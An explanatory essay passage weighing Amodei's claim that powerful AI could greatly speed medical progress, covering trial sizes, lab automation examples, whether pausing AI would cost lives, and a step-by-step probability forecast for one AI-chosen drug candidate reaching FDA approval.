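Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could also have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so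 many AI systems could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because people forget the equally curious features of bacteria that led nowhere. Amodei also accepts that experiments take time and that scientists have to repeat some of them. He very much doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year.

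Recent results make the idea of an AI researcher more plausible. AI made major advances in mathematics in 2026. In biology, Mion reported that Anthropic's AI, Claude, discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei's argument depends on discoveries of this kind.

CRISPR shows how long the next steps can take. Scientists demonstrated it as a gene-editing tool in 2012, and the FDA approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023, according to OpenAI. At that pace, a mechanism discovered in 2026 would lead to a treatment in about 2037. But later treatments can come much faster. In early 2025, researchers developed a personalised CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months. Treating other inherited diseases in a similar way might avoid much of the usual delay.

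Better drugs could also shorten trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups to detect a benefit. A standard approximation shows how much difference this makes:

people needed in each group ≈ 16/*d*²

A drug's benefit compared with placebo, *d*, is measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, a trial needs 400 people in each group if the drug is weak (*d* = 0.2), but only 25 if it is strong (*d* = 0.8).

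It takes less time to recruit patients for a small trial, but doctors still have to wait for the disease to run its course. A small trial can also miss dangerous side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 100, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 people taking the drug will have it.

Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, as an example of a fast process. Researchers could test them quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease would need a much longer trial, however well it worked.

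### Why biology may still hold AI back

Computers can check a mathematical proof quickly, but medicine has no equivalent. As Shaywitz points out, researchers have to wait for a brain disease to progress before they learn whether a drug worked, and no amount of computing power can speed that up.

AI does well in laboratories when feedback is quick. Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model proposed conditions, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 conditions and cut the cost of making protein by 40%, according to OpenAI. A company can't run six rounds of trials on patients in the same way.

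When AI speeds up the generation of ideas, more of them can be left waiting for tests. At Novartis, generative AI designed 15 million possible compounds for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Chemists made about 60 of them, which yielded one promising starting point for further work, according to The Next Web. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off discovery but could not bypass human safety trials, Fortune reported.

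An early marker that reliably predicted a drug's benefit would help. Shaywitz, who once worked on such markers at the drug company Merck, recalls that colleagues wanted a lot of evidence before they would stop a project because of one. Regulators demand even more before they let a marker replace the real outcome in a trial. If one company pays for this evidence, its competitors can use the marker too, so charities or governments may have to fund the work.

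The older record is therefore a good guide to how long trials will take, because their length depends more on patients and regulators than on software. It is less useful for predicting how many future drugs will work, since the drugs now finishing Phase II were developed with AI from about 2020.

### Whether slowing AI would cost lives

In September 2026, during a debate about AI safety, AI advocates argued that slowing the most advanced systems would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski replied in Axios that rhetoric is "no substitute for results".

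The shortage of results so far doesn't refute the argument, which is about future AI. The length of trials doesn't refute it either, because even if a drug takes ten years to develop, starting a year late means patients get it a year late, and some will die in that year. Cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74% of deaths worldwide, according to OpenAI, so even modest progress against them would save many people.

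Pausing development of the most advanced general models might barely delay new medicines. Scientists would still have today's models and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The investor Robert Nelsen told Primack and Rychlewski that the field needs more biological data and faster regulation. Governments and companies could work on both during a pause.

A rough formula separates these disagreements:

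lives lost to a pause = lives the medicines save each year × length of the pause in years × share of the pause that delays medicines × probability that AI delivers them

Suppose, for illustration, that the medicines would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would delay them by 0.3 years, and AI has a 50% chance of delivering them. The expected loss from the pause is then 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150,000 lives.

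People who favour a pause should count the lives lost by delaying cures, but they favour it because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, a pause that made it 0.015 percentage points less likely would save as many lives as the delay lost. A pause might reduce the risk by less than that if other countries kept developing AI, and it could do harm if the least careful developers took the lead.

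The answer therefore depends mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is and whether a pause would make it safer. Drug trials provide no evidence on either question. Amodei, who hopes for more from AI in medicine than almost anyone, also takes its dangers seriously. He describes them as the only obstacle to "a fundamentally positive future".

### A forecast for one drug candidate

Working through a single drug makes it easier to judge a promise about medicine in general. The procedure has six steps:

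1. Split the claim into stages, from finding a target to treating patients.
2. Mark the stages that AI makes faster or more successful.
3. Find base rates for how long each stage takes and how many drugs pass it.
4. Add up the times to find the earliest plausible date.
5. Discount evidence from anyone who gains when others believe the forecast.
6. State a probability, and decide in advance which results would change it.

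Suppose a company uses the best available AI to choose a drug candidate in January 2027 and promises FDA approval by the end of 2036. The company has already found the target and the molecule, so AI can save time only in the remaining stages.

| Stage | Average pace, months | Present rules with help from AI, months | Much faster trials, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical studies | 31 | 12 | 6 |
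| Human trials | 70 | 56 | 24 |
| FDA review | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 117 | 78 | 36 |
| Approval, if the drug works | October 2036 | July 2033 | January 2030 |

The first column uses the US averages from Sertkaya and colleagues. The second assumes that preclinical work takes 12 months, as it did for rentosertib. It also uses the estimate in OpenAI's paper that AI tools could shorten trials by 20%, and the paper's figure of 9.9 months for FDA review. The third column is an invented case in which regulators accept earlier evidence and companies run the phases almost without gaps. Even that case takes three times as long as the year or so Amodei thinks possible for a drug that works very well.

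The averages may be optimistic. OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. Even if that includes the FDA's review, a drug whose preclinical work took the average time would be approved in late 2037.

The next step is to estimate the odds of approval. A new candidate has a 4.5% chance at the usual success rates. Raising Phase I success to 75%, the rate Roland found for AI-enabled programmes, increases this to 7.2%. Faster trials don't change the odds that the drug works.

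The company may also say that its AI doubles the chance of success in Phase II. If that were true, the chance of approval would be 14.4%. But the company gains if investors believe it, and no outsider has confirmed it, so a cautious reader might think it 25% likely to be true. The overall estimate is then:

0.75 × 7.2% + 0.25 × 14.4% = 9%

The 9% is the chance of approval at any date. At the average pace, roughly half of the successful drugs would miss the deadline at the end of 2036, so the chance of approval in time is about 4.5%. If nine in ten would meet it with help from AI, the chance is about 8%. With much faster trials, it is close to 9%. The company's own timetable deserves little weight, since in January 2025 Isomorphic expected its first trial within a year, and 22 months later it had not announced one.

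The estimate should change as results arrive:

| Latest news | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|
| The company chooses the candidate | 9% |
| The drug enters Phase I | 13% |
| It passes Phase I | 18% |
| It passes Phase II | 50% |
| It passes Phase III | 92% |

Faster trials make only a modest difference for a single drug but a much larger one for a disease, because researchers can try again after a failure. Suppose five companies each choose a candidate for the same disease in January 2027, and their chances are independent. At the average pace, the chance that at least one candidate is approved by the end of 2036 is 21% (1 − 0.955⁵). The much faster trials leave time for three rounds of five candidates, which raises the chance to 76% (1 − 0.91¹⁵). Both chances would be lower if all the drugs acted on the same target, because they might all fail for the same reason.

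Under these timetables, for the FDA to approve a drug by August 2036, the later end of the range Amodei forecast, a company working at the average pace would need to have chosen it by November 2026. With help from AI under present rules, the company would have until February 2030, and with much faster trials, until August 2033. An approved drug isn't necessarily a cure, and Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months.

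If the forecast means that doctors can cure most diseases by August 2036, a reasonable probability is about 1% under present rules, and perhaps 5% to 10% if trials become as fast within the next few years as in the last column. These figures are judgements, because nothing comparable has ever happened. It is much more likely that scientists will have discovered how to cure many more diseases by then, since that doesn't require finished trials.

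Strong Phase II results would justify raising all these estimates. If 50 drugs aimed at new targets found by AI completed Phase II and at least 25 succeeded, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because the usual success rate of 28% would produce that result less than once in 1,000 times.
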